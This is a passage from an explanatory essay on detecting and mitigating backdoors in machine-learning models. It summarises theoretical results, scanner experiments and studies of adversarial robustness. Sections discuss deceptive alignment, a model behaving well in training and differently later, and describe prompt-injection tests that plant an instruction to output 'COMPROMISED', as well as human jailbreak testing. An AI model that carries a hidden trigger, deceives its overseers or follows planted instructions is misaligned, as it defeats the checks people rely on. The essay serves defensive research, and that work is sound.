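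Christiano and colleagues prove that, if computing time is no object, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. Their full proof gives limits for the constant: the defender can always achieve at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and nobody can guarantee more than $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, except that guessing always gives one half. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one input in 1,000, no method can guarantee much more than a coin flip. Random testing does worst against the rarest backdoors, whereas this defence does best against them.

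The defender works out what the clean model would have answered. He draws random inputs, labels them with the model he received and trains a new model on these examples. If the new model disagrees with the received one about the suspect input, he counts this as a vote for a backdoor. He repeats this with fresh samples and follows the majority.

A round can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the sample includes an input on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the new model learns from a corrupted example. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, the chance of this is at most one in five. The samples are independent, so over many rounds the corrupted ones are very unlikely to decide the vote. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that they make up even a quarter of the votes is below one in 20,000.

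The new model may also be wrong about the suspect input after learning from a clean sample. Christiano and colleagues use a known learning method whose chance of error on a random input is at most $d$ divided by roughly the number of examples, or about $5d\varepsilon$ here. Repetition doesn't remove this error, since an input that is hard to predict may be hard in every round. Accounting for this error's effect on the majority vote gives the bound of $15d\varepsilon$. This step also depends on the trigger being drawn at random, because the learner's error rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker who could pick the trigger would pick an input that the learner gets wrong.

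No method does much better, because an attacker can use $d$ inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. The attacker picks one combination at random for $f$ and flips only the answer on the trigger to get $f^*$. The new combination is just as random as the old one, so the change can't be detected from the model or the input.

Instead of retraining from scratch, the defender can pick a random model that mostly agrees with the one he received and compare the two models' answers on the suspect input. Christiano and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound this way. They consider this method more promising for real backdoors because it takes one draw instead of many rounds of training, and a practical version could start from the existing weights.

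The bound guarantees little for large networks. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from Christiano and colleagues' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, a 99% guarantee requires the backdoor to change fewer than one input in a trillion. Eve's whitelist covers one filer in 100,000, so the theorem would guarantee the IRS nothing better than guessing. In practice, learning often works much better than VC bounds suggest, which would help a defence based on retraining.

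### Spotting a trigger by the depth of a leaf

For some kinds of model, such as decision trees, the defender doesn't have to train anything. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about an input, where each answer determines the next question until the path ends at a leaf, which contains the verdict. The depth of a leaf is the number of different questions on the path to it. If the answers to all questions are independent fair coin flips, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The defence that Christiano and colleagues propose rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

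Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes the output on at most $2^{-40}$ of all inputs, or about one in a trillion. If the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the altered one, the two paths contain at most $a + b$ different questions. Any input with the same answers to these questions follows both paths too, so the trees' outputs differ on it just as they do on the trigger. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total. This share can be at most $2^{-40}$, so $a + b$ must be at least 40, and the trigger must reach depth 20 or more in at least one of the trees.

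A random input rarely reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, and a random input reaches each with probability at most $2^{-20}$, so the chance of reaching any of them is at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.095%.

The defender rejects the input if it reaches depth 20 or more in the tree he received. If the tree is clean, he wrongly rejects fewer than one random input in 1,000. If the tree has a backdoor, he misses the trigger only when its depth is less than 20 in the altered tree, which means its depth in the original tree is more than 20. The attacker fixed the original tree before the random draw, so this also happens less than once in 1,000 games. The defender therefore wins more than 99.9% of the time, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

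The same check would fail without the input. Clean trees can also have deep leaves, so finding one in Eve's tree would prove nothing, but it is suspicious if the filing that has just arrived lands in one. Depth is also an intuitive thing to check, because singling out one filer among 100 million takes about 27 yes-or-no questions, so a tree needs a long path to treat one person specially.

The answers in real filings are not coin flips, though. If nearly all filers gave the same answers to the first 20 questions, nearly all of their filings would reach a deep leaf and the check would reject them. The proof requires the features of an input to be independent, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for related models and perhaps for other distributions.

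A defence is called mechanistic if it examines how the model computes its answer to the suspect input, as this one does. A version for logical formulas, which looks for steps that receive an unusual combination of values, can miss the trigger. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every step receives every combination of values with probability at least one in eight, so no single step looks unusual. Rewriting this formula in an equivalent, simpler form produces a part that is true almost only on the trigger, so a working defence might have to rewrite the formula first.

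### When seeing the trigger doesn't help

The learning method in the general theorem takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the models in a class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, and the defence becomes efficient for small enough $\varepsilon$. For decision trees, detection can even be faster than learning. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general Boolean circuits, which compute their answers using AND, OR and NOT operations.

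The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of cryptography relies on. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions.

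Under these assumptions, the attacker can choose a clean circuit and a backdoored circuit that differ only on the trigger. An efficient defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than a coin flip at telling them apart. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always succeed against such a rare backdoor, so the only obstacle is computation.

Circuits and neural networks can express essentially the same functions, so no efficient defence works for every neural network either. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, in which only a few operations run in sequence. In a related result, Ball and colleagues (2025) show, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external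 filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

In the constructions so far, the attacker writes the model directly or tampers with the random numbers in its training. Most researchers who put backdoors into language models instead add examples with unwanted responses to the training data, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their code-writing models. In an October preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that backdoors of this kind cannot have cryptographic protection.

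In this argument, the attacker labels examples by a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and training has to produce a model that applies the rule to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work on new triggers. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is in the input, and otherwise it affects the weights only through the labels.

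Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each experiment, the attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers and behave normally otherwise. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise triggers, using as many labelled examples as the attacker. The experiments used five rules to define triggers. Two applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The first checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The second multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The other three rules came from earlier attacks on text. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 50%.

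| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum of all numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacked models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

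The result doesn't solve the IRS's problem, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative labelled triggers and treats rebuilding the rule as separate from discovering that a backdoor exists. The IRS could learn to recognise the rest of Eve's clients if it had already caught thousands of them and she had planted the backdoor only through labels. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights, controls the randomness of training or tailors the training inputs to a secret key. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that puts cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. It is meant to stop anyone without the key from finding an input that sets off the backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

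Another of Kaneko's experiments comes closer to finding a trigger without prior knowledge of it. The backdoor was active only if a prompt contained all of its secret strings, of which there were between 1 and 10. The defender used Piccolo, an existing program for trigger inversion, to search for inputs that make a model produce a chosen output. She then ran the backdoored model on these candidates and used its responses as labels. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

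Knowing which response to look for gave the search an important advantage. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would have to guess it first. If a backdoor inserts subtle security holes into code, there may be no single response to search for.

### Scanning the model or inspecting its inputs

Practical detectors also differ in whether they examine the model alone or check inputs as they arrive. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a scanner for image classifiers. The auditor has the model's weights and a small set of clean images, but has never seen the trigger. She keeps the weights fixed and trains a separate low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, to fit each class the model can output. Because a backdoor already contains a shortcut to the attacker's target class, adapting the model towards that class should require only a small change, in much the same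 direction as the existing weights.

The scanner measures the size of the change and its alignment with the weights, puts the two measurements on a common scale, and subtracts the size from the alignment to get a score for each class. The auditor suspects the class with the highest score. She runs the test once with clean images and once with images generated from the model itself. If the same class scores highest both times, she has more reason to trust the result.

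Arazzi and Nocera tested the scanner on four image datasets and four network designs, with backdoors planted by altering 20% of the training data. It identified the correct target class for 86.7% of the backdoored models, compared with 80.0% for the best rival scanner and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse, an older method based on reconstructing the trigger. In a set of 89 backdoored models, the two tests gave the same answer about 70% of the time, and that answer was correct in 98% of those cases.

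These figures measure how well the scanner identifies the target in models that have a backdoor. On 48 clean models, the two tests agreed on a suspect class 12 times, a false alarm rate of 25%. Weak backdoors are also harder to find. When attackers altered only 1% of the training data in one dataset, the scanner's picks included the true target 42% of the time, even though it picked three classes on average. The Narcissus attack, which gives all its doctored images their correct labels, defeated every scanner in the comparison. Arazzi and Nocera's scanner also performs worse on models trained to evade it.

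Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, take the other approach, for models that recognise speakers or spoken commands. Their detector needs no access to the weights and sees only the label that the model gives each recording. It looks for two ways in which triggers behave differently from ordinary speech:

- Some triggers are too robust. Mixing a recording with someone else's speech should often change the label, but a strong trigger keeps the label fixed.
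- Others are too fragile. Background noise, a slight change of speed or the echo of a room should leave the label alone, but it may disable the trigger, and the label then changes.

For each recording, the detector runs the model 26 extra times, on 11 mildly distorted versions and 15 mixtures. It compares the pattern of label changes with the patterns from clean recordings and flags the recording if they differ too much. The detector therefore has to be set up again for each model, but it doesn't need examples of an attack.

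In tests by Wang and colleagues, the new detector scored a triggered recording as more suspicious than a clean one 97.9% of the time, averaged over seven attacks on a speaker recognition model. Its average equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses triggered recordings as often as it flags clean ones, was 4.5%. The average was 13.5% for STRIP, an earlier detector that looks only for triggers that are too robust. STRIP was almost perfect against added sounds but had an error rate of about 30% when the trigger was the echo of a particular room or a change in emotional tone. The new detector's equal error rate rose to about 11% with two other network designs that recognise spoken commands.

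A check can examine an input that contains the trigger and still fail if it tests for the wrong property. The other rival methods scored at or below chance because their assumptions didn't suit the task. One of them, SCALE-UP, changes the strength of the input and checks whether the label stays the same. The speech model first adjusted every recording to a standard level, which cancelled the change. SCALE-UP scored above 98% in a separate test on a system without that adjustment.

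The image scanner's 86.7% and the speech detector's 97.9% come from different tasks, naming one class out of many and ranking two recordings, and from different models and attacks, so they don't show which approach is better. The scanner can flag a backdoor before anyone uses the model, while the speech detector can react only when a trigger arrives. Both experiments mostly used strong backdoors, with a fifth of the training data altered, although a handful of altered examples can be enough to create one.

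Neither method transfers directly to a language model that writes free text. The scanner trains one adapter for each possible output class, and free text has no fixed set of classes. The speech detector counts how often a label changes, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so an operator would first need a way to decide which differences in wording matter.

### A model that behaves well only in training

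Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. In the analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is a model that always behaves well and $f^*$ is the deceptive one. The trigger is an input containing signs that training is over. A developer may be unable to tell from the model alone that it is deceptive, but might still recognise when it is about to act differently.

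The theorem implies that the defender can win the game if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$ and he has enough computing time. It is reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is this small because, as ARC points out, if the deceptive model differed from the good one on more than a tiny share of training inputs, training would often encounter the bad behaviour and correct it.

But the analogy is weakest on the random choice of trigger, which is what makes the game winnable. When a deceptive model misbehaves depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than on chance, and nothing ensures that a fresh model would get that input right. Retraining is an especially doubtful defence because ordinary training may be what produces deceptive models. A model trained from scratch on the same kind of data could turn out deceptive too, and the majority vote would then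 favour the bad answer. ARC has similar doubts about other methods that look for a simpler or more typical model, since deception might be part of a simple and general strategy.

The negative result doesn't apply directly to ordinarily trained models either, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic construction in the proof. But trained networks are hard for people to understand even when nobody has deliberately obfuscated them, so ARC still treats hidden mechanisms as a practical problem.

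Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. In the construction for circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. A record of training might similarly help expose a deceptive model, although nobody has shown that it does.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which would look for the part of the model that recognises the end of training. If that part is active on the suspect input but inactive on nearly all training inputs, a monitor could flag the input, much as the depth check flags a rare leaf. This wouldn't require training a second model and trusting its answer. So far they have few examples of such defences beyond decision trees. They also suggest changing the game, for instance by giving the defender a record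 of the attacker's computation, to see whether that makes efficient detection possible.

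## Whether to correct one answer or repair the whole model

The IRS may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if it cannot tell whether Eve's model has one. This is called mitigation, and Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods work even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The IRS could use mitigation to produce a clean replacement for the whole model or to correct its answer on a single filing. Both guarantees depend on an assumption about the true answers, but neither requires the IRS to trust Eve.

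### A program that adds wrongly

The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, which means that results wrap round to 0 after $n - 1$, as on a clock. It gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To add $x$ and $y$, a user picks a random number $u$ and calls the program three times:

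1. Compute $x + u$.
2. Compute $y - u$.
3. Add the two results.

The $u$ cancels, so the final result is $x + y$ if all three calls are correct. With $n = 100$, $x = 37$, $y = 45$ and $u = 80$, the three results are 17, 65 and 82. The user almost never submits 37 + 45 itself, so a program error on that sum hardly matters.

Each call fails with a probability of about 15%. The chance that at least one of the three fails is at most 45%, so a run gives the right answer at least 55% of the time. That guarantee is lower than the 85% chance that the program is right about 37 + 45. But repeating the same question always produces the same answer, while each new $u$ gives an independent chance of being right. The majority answer from 1,001 runs is wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

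The argument fails if the errors are not scattered at random. If the programmer deliberately made every sum that starts with 37 come out wrong, only 1% of all additions would be affected, but the first call would fail every time when $x = 37$, because it always includes $x$. Eve decides where her model makes errors, so a method for her model has to work wherever she puts them.

### What counts as clean

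Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of mitigator. Both can query the suspect model and may also use correctly labelled examples. A global mitigator outputs a complete new model. A local mitigator also receives an input and outputs only the answer to it, which makes it a per-query check.

Neither kind of mitigation guarantees a correct answer for every input. The defender first decides what kind of model she would trust, such as one she could have trained honestly herself. Mitigation is secure if its output is practically the same as that of such a model, no matter which accurate model Eve supplied. The clean model may still pass a fraudulent filing from a man on Eve's whitelist, but Eve cannot influence whether it does. Accidental failures can also remain. If honest training tends to miss fraud by some unusual kind of small business, the clean model may miss it too.

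Mitigation requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the IRS can confirm with random tests. The true answers must also follow a pattern of a known kind, which the IRS usually has to assume. Finally, mitigation must take less work than training a new model.

### Rebuilding the whole model

The global method applies to inputs made up of $n$ yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1, where every combination is equally likely. Multiplying some of the features together gives a parity, which is also 1 or −1. Every function of the features is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the rule "flag the filing if both features are 1" outputs 1 for a flag and −1 otherwise, and equals

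$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2.$$

The method assumes that the true answers are close to a function whose weights are all either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. In this example, $\tau$ is one half. The mitigator then works in two steps:

1. It queries Eve's model to find the parities with large weights, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which does this without trying all $2^n$ parities.
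2. It estimates the weight of each parity on this list from fresh labelled examples and adds up the results to get a new model.

Eve cannot influence the list if her model is accurate enough. Two functions that nearly always agree have nearly the same weights, so each weight in her model is within $\tau/3$ of the true one. The parities that matter therefore have weights of at least $2\tau/3$ in her model and the others at most $\tau/3$, so every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. The new weights come from data that Eve didn't supply.

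The theorem requires a very low error rate, at most $(\tau/12)^2$ for yes-or-no answers, or about 0.17% in the example. No weight can be larger than 1, so the theorem never covers a model with an error rate above 1 in 144. Eve's model, which is wrong about 10% of filings, far exceeds this limit.

The mitigator saves the most time on more complicated rules, but these require Eve's model to be even more accurate. One example is decision trees that ask up to $\log_2 n$ questions, which is about ten for $n = 1{,}000$ features. The standard way to learn them from random examples takes time that grows like $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no method can do it in time bounded by a fixed power of $n$. The mitigator does run within such a bound, but with 1,000 features the theorem requires Eve's model to be wrong on no more than one input in 36 million.

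### Correcting one answer from distant ones

A local mitigator can avoid rebuilding the model. Suppose Eve supplies a second model that estimates how much tax each person owes. The true amount is close to a linear function of the numbers on the filing, meaning a fixed sum plus a fixed multiple of each number. Eve has made the model badly wrong for one man. If filings are spread evenly over a region with no holes or dents, the IRS can correct his estimate as follows:

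1. Draw a random filing from the region.
2. Draw a second filing on the straight line that runs from the man's filing through the first one. The method chooses its position so that the second filing, taken by itself, is also a uniformly random one.
3. Ask the model about both filings and extend the line through the two answers back to the man's filing.
4. Repeat with new random filings and take the median.

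Suppose the two filings are at distances of 8 and 10 from the man's, and the model's answers are \$6,000 and \$7,000. The tax rises by \$500 per unit of distance, so the estimate for the man is \$2,000. This estimate doesn't use the model's own answer about him. If the model is badly wrong on 5% of filings, each of the two random filings has a 5% chance of being one of those, wherever Eve has put the errors. Both answers are good at least 90% of the time, and the remaining estimates have little effect on the median.

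Small errors are a bigger problem because extending the line magnifies them. If each answer in the example could be \$10 off, the estimate could be \$90 off. The magnification grows with the number of features, because almost all points in a high-dimensional region are near its edge, so the two random filings tend to be close together and far from the man's. For a corrected answer within $\delta$ of the right one, the theorem requires most of the original answers to be within $\delta/(20n)$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 100 features and a tolerance of \$1,000, most answers must be within 50 cents. The linear formula must match the true amounts equally closely.

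Local mitigation can need less data than learning the whole function because it needs only one of the function's values. Learning a linear function of $n$ features takes at least about $n$ labelled examples, since there are $n$ coefficients to find. The local mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on $n$. For linear functions this saves little, as a few hundred examples are often easy to get. The saving is larger for polynomials of degree $d$, where the number of examples needed to learn from scratch grows at least as fast as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $d$. The local mitigator draws $d + 1$ points on a line, compared with two for a linear function. But the magnification also grows, to roughly $(nd^2)^d$. For 100 features and degree 2, that is a factor of about 160,000, ignoring constants.

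In the basic version, Eve can choose where the corrected answer falls within the tolerance, so she could consistently lower the man's bill by almost \$1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues give an improved version for cases where the true amounts differ from the linear formula only by random noise. This version compares the model's answers with labelled examples to measure the bias Eve has introduced, then subtracts it. The corrected answers are then right on average, and errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$. For 100 features, the factor falls from 100 to 63, again ignoring constants.

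### Why nearby points are not enough

Randomized smoothing also combines the answers to many queries, but all of them are close to the input. If Eve has made her model pass every filing that resembles a listed person's, smoothing therefore returns the wrong answer and certifies it as robust. Her tampering barely changes the model's average accuracy, because few filings resemble those of people on the list. An attacker may not need to control the training, since Goldwasser and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which poisoned data was enough to defeat smoothing.

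A local mitigator also chooses its queries based on the man's filing, but each query by itself looks like a random filing. Suppose the areas Eve has corrupted contain one filing in 100,000. The chance that at least one of 100 queries lands in them is at most 0.1%, even if Eve knows the method and chooses which filing the IRS has to correct. In the defendability game the roles were reversed, with the attacker choosing the clean model and the trigger drawn at random.

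Smoothing assumes only that similar inputs have the same answer, which is usually true of photographs. A local mitigator makes the stronger assumption that a rule connects the answer for one input to the answers for distant ones. Addition and linear tax formulas have such a rule, but nobody knows one for judging whether a taxpayer is hiding income or whether medical advice is harmful. Until someone finds one, local mitigators have no obvious use for language models.

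### When mitigation saves nothing

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A mitigator that worked for every possible distribution of inputs and answers would also work when Eve is honest and her model is perfect. Mitigation would then amount to learning the true answers with the help of someone who will answer any question.

In 2009, Feldman showed that help from a model like Eve's doesn't generally make learning faster if the method has to succeed for every distribution. A learner without Eve's model can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and run the mitigator on it. When the mitigator asks about an input in the sample, the learner looks up the answer. It can make up answers about any other input, because those inputs don't exist in this population. The mitigator must still succeed, since it has to work for every distribution, and because the sample is large,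 what it learns also holds for the real population. The learner therefore gets a clean model without Eve's model, in about the same time as the mitigator would take with it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a mitigator can be useless even when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose the true answer to each input was set by a coin flip. Knowing one answer then doesn't help predict any other, so a mitigator can only memorise answers and guess the rest. If the mitigator uses 10,000 labelled examples and a million queries, a learner without the model can do equally well with about two million labelled examples. Both arguments concern mitigators that can only query the model, so they don't settle whether access to the weights would help.

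### Computing after the input arrives

Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, so an honest developer also has to choose between improving the model and doing more work on each query. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove that for certain tasks, work done after the input arrives can provide protection that no fixed model can.

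In one set-up, a developer trains a model and publishes it together with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. An attacker studies both and then sends inputs. The developer has an adversarial defence if, against every attacker within a given budget, the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs, or both. In an active adversarial defence, the developer may do further computation after seeing the input and return the result instead of the published model's answer. In both cases, the published model must have a low average error.

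Let $S$ be the number of basic operations available for training. Gluch and colleagues construct a task with an active defence that uses about $S$ operations for training and about $\sqrt{S}$ for each input. It withstands attackers who also have about $S$ operations. A fixed model with the same training budget fails against much weaker attackers, who need only about $\sqrt{S}$ times the operations it takes to run the model once. This holds if running the model takes far fewer than $\sqrt{S}$ operations. For example, if $S$ is a trillion and we ignore smaller factors, the active defence uses a million operations per input and withstands attackers with a trillion. A fixed model that takes 1,000 operations to run fails against an attacker with a billion.

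The task involves a long calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result, so extra processors don't speed it up much. Each question contains one stage of this calculation and a short proof that the stage is genuine. A valid answer to a question at stage $\ell$ contains any stage from $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$ onward, with its own proof. For example, a question at stage 10,000 needs an answer at stage 10,100 or later. Natural questions come from very early stages. Half are encrypted, which hides the stage but still lets the model calculate with it.

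Every valid answer is also a valid question, so the attacker can keep feeding the model's answers back to it. Starting from stage 1, about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach stage one million. In general, a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{S}$ is enough to pass every stage that training could have reached, so the model must fail on one of the questions along the way. The attacker encrypts that question and mixes it with natural questions, so the flagging rule cannot pick it out.

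An active defence can answer this question by starting from the stage given in the question and continuing the calculation for roughly another $\sqrt{S}$ steps. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a much later stage, because someone would first have had to do all the computation needed to reach it. In a second task, which uses data in place of computation, the active defence draws about $K$ examples in training and $\sqrt{K}$ fresh ones when a question arrives. It withstands attackers with about $K$ examples, while fixed models fail against attackers with little more than $\sqrt{K}$.

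### Why the gap disappears for classification

Both tasks are generative, which here means that a question can have many valid answers. In a classification task each question has only one, which lets the developer turn an active defence into a fixed one. She publishes a rule that uses one of two tests, chosen by a private coin flip during training. The first test flags an input if the active defence would flag it, and the second flags it if the active defence's answer differs from the published model's. The second test works for classification because, when the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. In a generative task both could be valid, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

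Gluch and colleagues also prove that every classification task an efficient program can learn has either an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A transferable attack is a single method of producing inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender within a given budget. The stronger side has a budget of about $S$ and can beat opponents with budgets below about $\sqrt{S}$. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side must have a good strategy that a random mixture of fairly few programs can approximate. In their first generative task, neither a defence nor a transferable attack exists when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

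The dichotomy's guarantees can be weak. In one version, either an attack makes every weaker defender wrong on at least 10% of its inputs, or a defence keeps the model's error on attacked inputs below 25%. But the defence also counts as successful with a higher error if the rule flags attacked and natural inputs at rates that differ by as little as one in 20,000.

Gluch and colleagues built the generative tasks specifically to create a gap, and their proofs assume several advanced cryptographic tools. The gap also depends on a limit on the published model's computation per answer. If the active defence's procedure fitted within that limit, the developer could publish it as the model, and the gap would close. The result therefore doesn't show that a separate check is better than a model allowed the same amount of computation. The procedure also never uses the published model, so it is a poor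 description of a language model that reasons for longer before answering.

Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues of query-time defences for image classifiers. None of the defences improved on fixed models when attackers adapted to them, and all of them required more computation per answer.

### What longer reasoning does for language models

More recent experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have had better results. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt, which the attacker filled with text meant to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer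 plus one. In another, web pages contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the success rate of most of these attacks fell towards zero.

Human attackers still got o1-preview to violate its content policies. Forty testers tried at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for a success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three in between. Zaremba and colleagues then tested each level against 80 prompts that had worked at the other four. These prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison somewhat favors the highest level, because all 80 of its prompts came from levels that were easier to attack.

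More reasoning made little difference when the policy was ambiguous. An attacker could remove the obvious bad intent from a request and still get useful information, and it was unclear whether the answer broke any rule. Some prompts also caused o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack, though an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. But when the attacker could see the reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

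Images were another weak point. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that on 200 photos altered to fool Google's Bard, the error rate of the image-reading version of o1 fell from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. They suggest that extra computation helps more when the attacked inputs have components similar to the training data. They tested this on three related models with different amounts of adversarial training on images. Each model chose a label for the same photos from 30 options, either immediately or after reasoning.

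| Adversarial training | Original photos, immediate answer | Original photos, after reasoning | Altered photos, immediate answer | Altered photos, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On the altered photos, reasoning added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and 9.5 and 11 points for the two models with it. Only the two larger gains met McDonald and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance, but with 200 photos, the difference between the gains could partly be chance. The effect of training is clearer. On altered photos, a lightly trained model that answered immediately did better than an untrained model that reasoned first, by 56% to 44.5%. Combining heavy training with reasoning worked best. But when answering immediately, both trained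 models were about eight points worse than the untrained one at labelling the original photos.

A second experiment shows a larger difference between the models. The attacker had full access to each one and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To make the models do extra computation, McDonald and colleagues added text to the prompt that described the object correctly, told the model to trust this text over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. When the attacker could make large changes to the image, the average number of steps needed rose only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, but from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The lightly trained model also benefited when the attacker could make only smaller changes, and its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2. However, repeating the right answer in the prompt is quite different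 from reasoning, and a real operator wouldn't know what to repeat.

They also tested a larger model that does reason, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion parameters. Letting it reason for thousands of tokens significantly improved its accuracy on the altered photos only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. They didn't put a backdoor in the model in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would protect a user from a supplier like Eve.

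## What each approach costs, and how often it raises false alarms

An operator who lets a model reason for longer pays for the extra computation on every query, as with any per-query check. A developer pays for a model-level check once per model version. Which is cheaper depends largely on how many queries each version answers.

### When a one-off check is cheaper

Let $C$ be the cost of checking one version of a model, $c$ the cost of checking one query, and $N$ the number of queries the version answers before it is replaced. The two approaches cost the same when $N = C/c$, and the one-off check is cheaper when $N$ is larger.

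The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer runs three million random tests at ten cents each, so $C$ is \$300,000. Checking a query costs a hundredth of a cent, so the two approaches cost the same after three billion queries, which a service with 100 million queries a day reaches in 30 days. If the developer replaces the model every two weeks, checking every query costs \$140,000 per version, less than half the cost of the tests. If she replaces it every 90 days, this costs \$900,000 per version, three times as much as the tests.

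Frequent updates therefore favour per-query checks, while high traffic favours the one-off check. The break-even point comes after three days at a billion queries a day, and after about eight years at a million a day. The largest services have both high traffic and frequent updates, so neither approach has an obvious advantage for them.

The cost $C$ can be hard to predict, since a formal verifier may finish in seconds or never finish. The cost $c$ must also include handling false alarms. If the check wrongly flags one query in 1,000 and a person spends \$2 worth of time on each flag, this adds 0.2 cents per query, 20 times the cost of the check. The break-even point then falls from 30 days to about a day and a half.

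A model that passes all three million tests may still fail up to 100 times a day at this service, and only a per-query check can catch any of those failures.

### Classifiers and probes on deployed models

Anthropic and Google have published measurements of the checks they developed for their language models. All the figures here are the companies' own.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, in which separate language models screen the user's prompts and the model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. The system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first system cut the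 success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

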